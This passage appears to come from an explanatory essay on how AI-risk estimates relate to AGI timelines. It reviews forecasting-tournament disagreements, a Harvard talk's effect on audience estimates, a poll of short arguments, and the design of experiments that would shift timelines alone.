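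The participants' beliefs may have been flexible despite that small figure. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between them in percentage points can't shrink, even though each of them could still move a long way. Expected narrowing is therefore a demanding test. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic at 1% who would move to 3.4% after one answer and 0.4% after the other.

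The weak cruxes are more informative about timelines. Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither side's risk estimates depended much on how AI would affect the economy in the next few years, or on whether it would gain many of the abilities they asked about. If those estimates depended strongly on timelines, news that AI had reached a difficult milestone by 2030 should have been among the most informative events. However, concerned participants who already expected rapid progress would learn little from seeing it, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks that better measures of AI progress might produce better cruxes. Still, participants predicted that evidence of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates more than evidence of rapid progress.

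### Disagreement over the next thousand years

The two sides were much closer on a longer-range question about a wider set of harms, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They may mostly agree about what AI will lead to but disagree about when, or their forecasts may have been closer because they were answering a different question.

The question did change in two ways at once. The original one covered extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The new one also counted misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. It extended the period from 2100 to a thousand years. A third question from the project changed only the outcome and kept the deadline of 2100:

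| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Counting disasters that leave many survivors reduces the ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' about fivefold, roughly a third of the total narrowing on a logarithmic scale. So part of the apparent agreement comes from asking about a less extreme outcome. But the ratio is still 32, and the gap in percentage points is wider than before. The rest of the narrowing comes from some combination of the longer period and the addition of low wellbeing.

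The way each side spread its probability for the wider set of harms over time is better evidence for the timing interpretation. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years gives only about 2.7% by 2100. The two sides would therefore disagree greatly about this century even if they used the same list of harms.

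The dispute seems to be partly about timing, but about how long powerful AI would take to displace humans as the main force shaping the future rather than when AGI will arrive. Both sides thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long delay that sceptics expect between the two events as something still to explain. A sceptic who became convinced that AGI would arrive in 2030 might not change their risk estimate, because it is the displacement of humans that they expect to take centuries.

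The displacement dates are hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "displace" covers people who follow the advice of AI systems that truly represent their interests, or people who gradually enhance themselves until they are no longer biological. The same reader thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Medians for a combined list of harms also don't show whether the two sides had the same harms in mind, since one side's 40% might be mostly extinction and the other's 30% mostly misery.

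### A lecture at Harvard and a poll of short arguments

Less committed audiences can change their risk estimates quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys conducted at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

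Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

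Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with risk estimates. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, meaning that less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. A researcher who surveyed people only after the talk might have attributed this correlation to years of study rather than to the hour of argument that produced it.

The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel some pressure to agree. Listeners also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out the kind of policy response that reassured participants in 2023. Most importantly, the survey had no question about when listeners expected advanced AI, so it is unclear whether some also left with shorter timelines or whether the arguments about danger alone raised their risk estimates.

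Short written arguments have less effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 Americans, who estimated the risk before and after reading one of eleven arguments. About 65% gave the same answer, 20% went up and 15% went down, for an average increase of about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and readers found it more compelling than most of the real ones. In an earlier round that showed counterarguments below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. How people entered their answers also affected how often they changed them. A shift of a point or two in such a poll could easily come from the procedure.

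### Experiments that change timelines alone

The most direct test would randomly give some people evidence that AGI is near and others evidence that it is far off, then ask everyone to forecast both AGI's arrival and the risk of catastrophe. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average in temperament, background and prior beliefs, so any difference in their catastrophe forecasts would come from the evidence. Searches found no such experiment that measured catastrophe forecasts. None of the short readings in Field's experiment was designed to change only the date when people expected AGI.

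In the closest experiment, which concerned jobs, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, told 2,440 American adults that experts expected job-threatening "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as a universal basic income. Participants given a date were somewhat more concerned than those given none. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible.

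This is at most weak evidence that timelines don't influence worry, because the readings did little to change when participants themselves expected automation. People who don't believe the date they are given have no reason to worry more or less, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they did believe it. Losing a job also differs from a global catastrophe, since a worker may expect to retrain or retire before 2060 but can't do much to prepare for extinction.

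An experiment on catastrophe forecasts would therefore have to measure how far it moved people's timelines as well as their risk estimates. The influence per year is then:

effect of timeline on risk = difference in average risk between groups / difference in average timeline between groups

If one group ends up expecting AGI four years earlier than the other and puts the risk two percentage points higher, dividing the difference in risk by the difference in timelines gives half a point of added risk for each year sooner. When the readings barely change timeline forecasts, the divisor is close to zero and the result is almost meaningless.

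The calculation also assumes that the evidence affects risk estimates only by changing timelines. An article about companies racing to build AGI would violate this assumption, because readers might think a race is dangerous whenever AGI arrives. Forecasts of computing power or of the length of tasks AI can complete would be more likely to satisfy it, if each group's version were equally technical and calm. Another group could read evidence about danger that doesn't mention dates. If that group's timelines shortened, risk estimates would be influencing timelines too.

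Such a study would have to be large. If the readings separate the groups' timelines by three years and McAleese's guess is right, their risk estimates should differ by three percentage points. AI researchers' risk estimates have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so each group would need about 920 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Also asking everyone for a risk estimate before the readings would reduce this to about 330 per group, if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. The expert panel, with 339 experts in total, would be too small, but a survey the size of the one Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 would be large enough. Half of each group could estimate the risk by 2100 and the other half the risk given AGI, to show how much of any effect came only from the arithmetic link.
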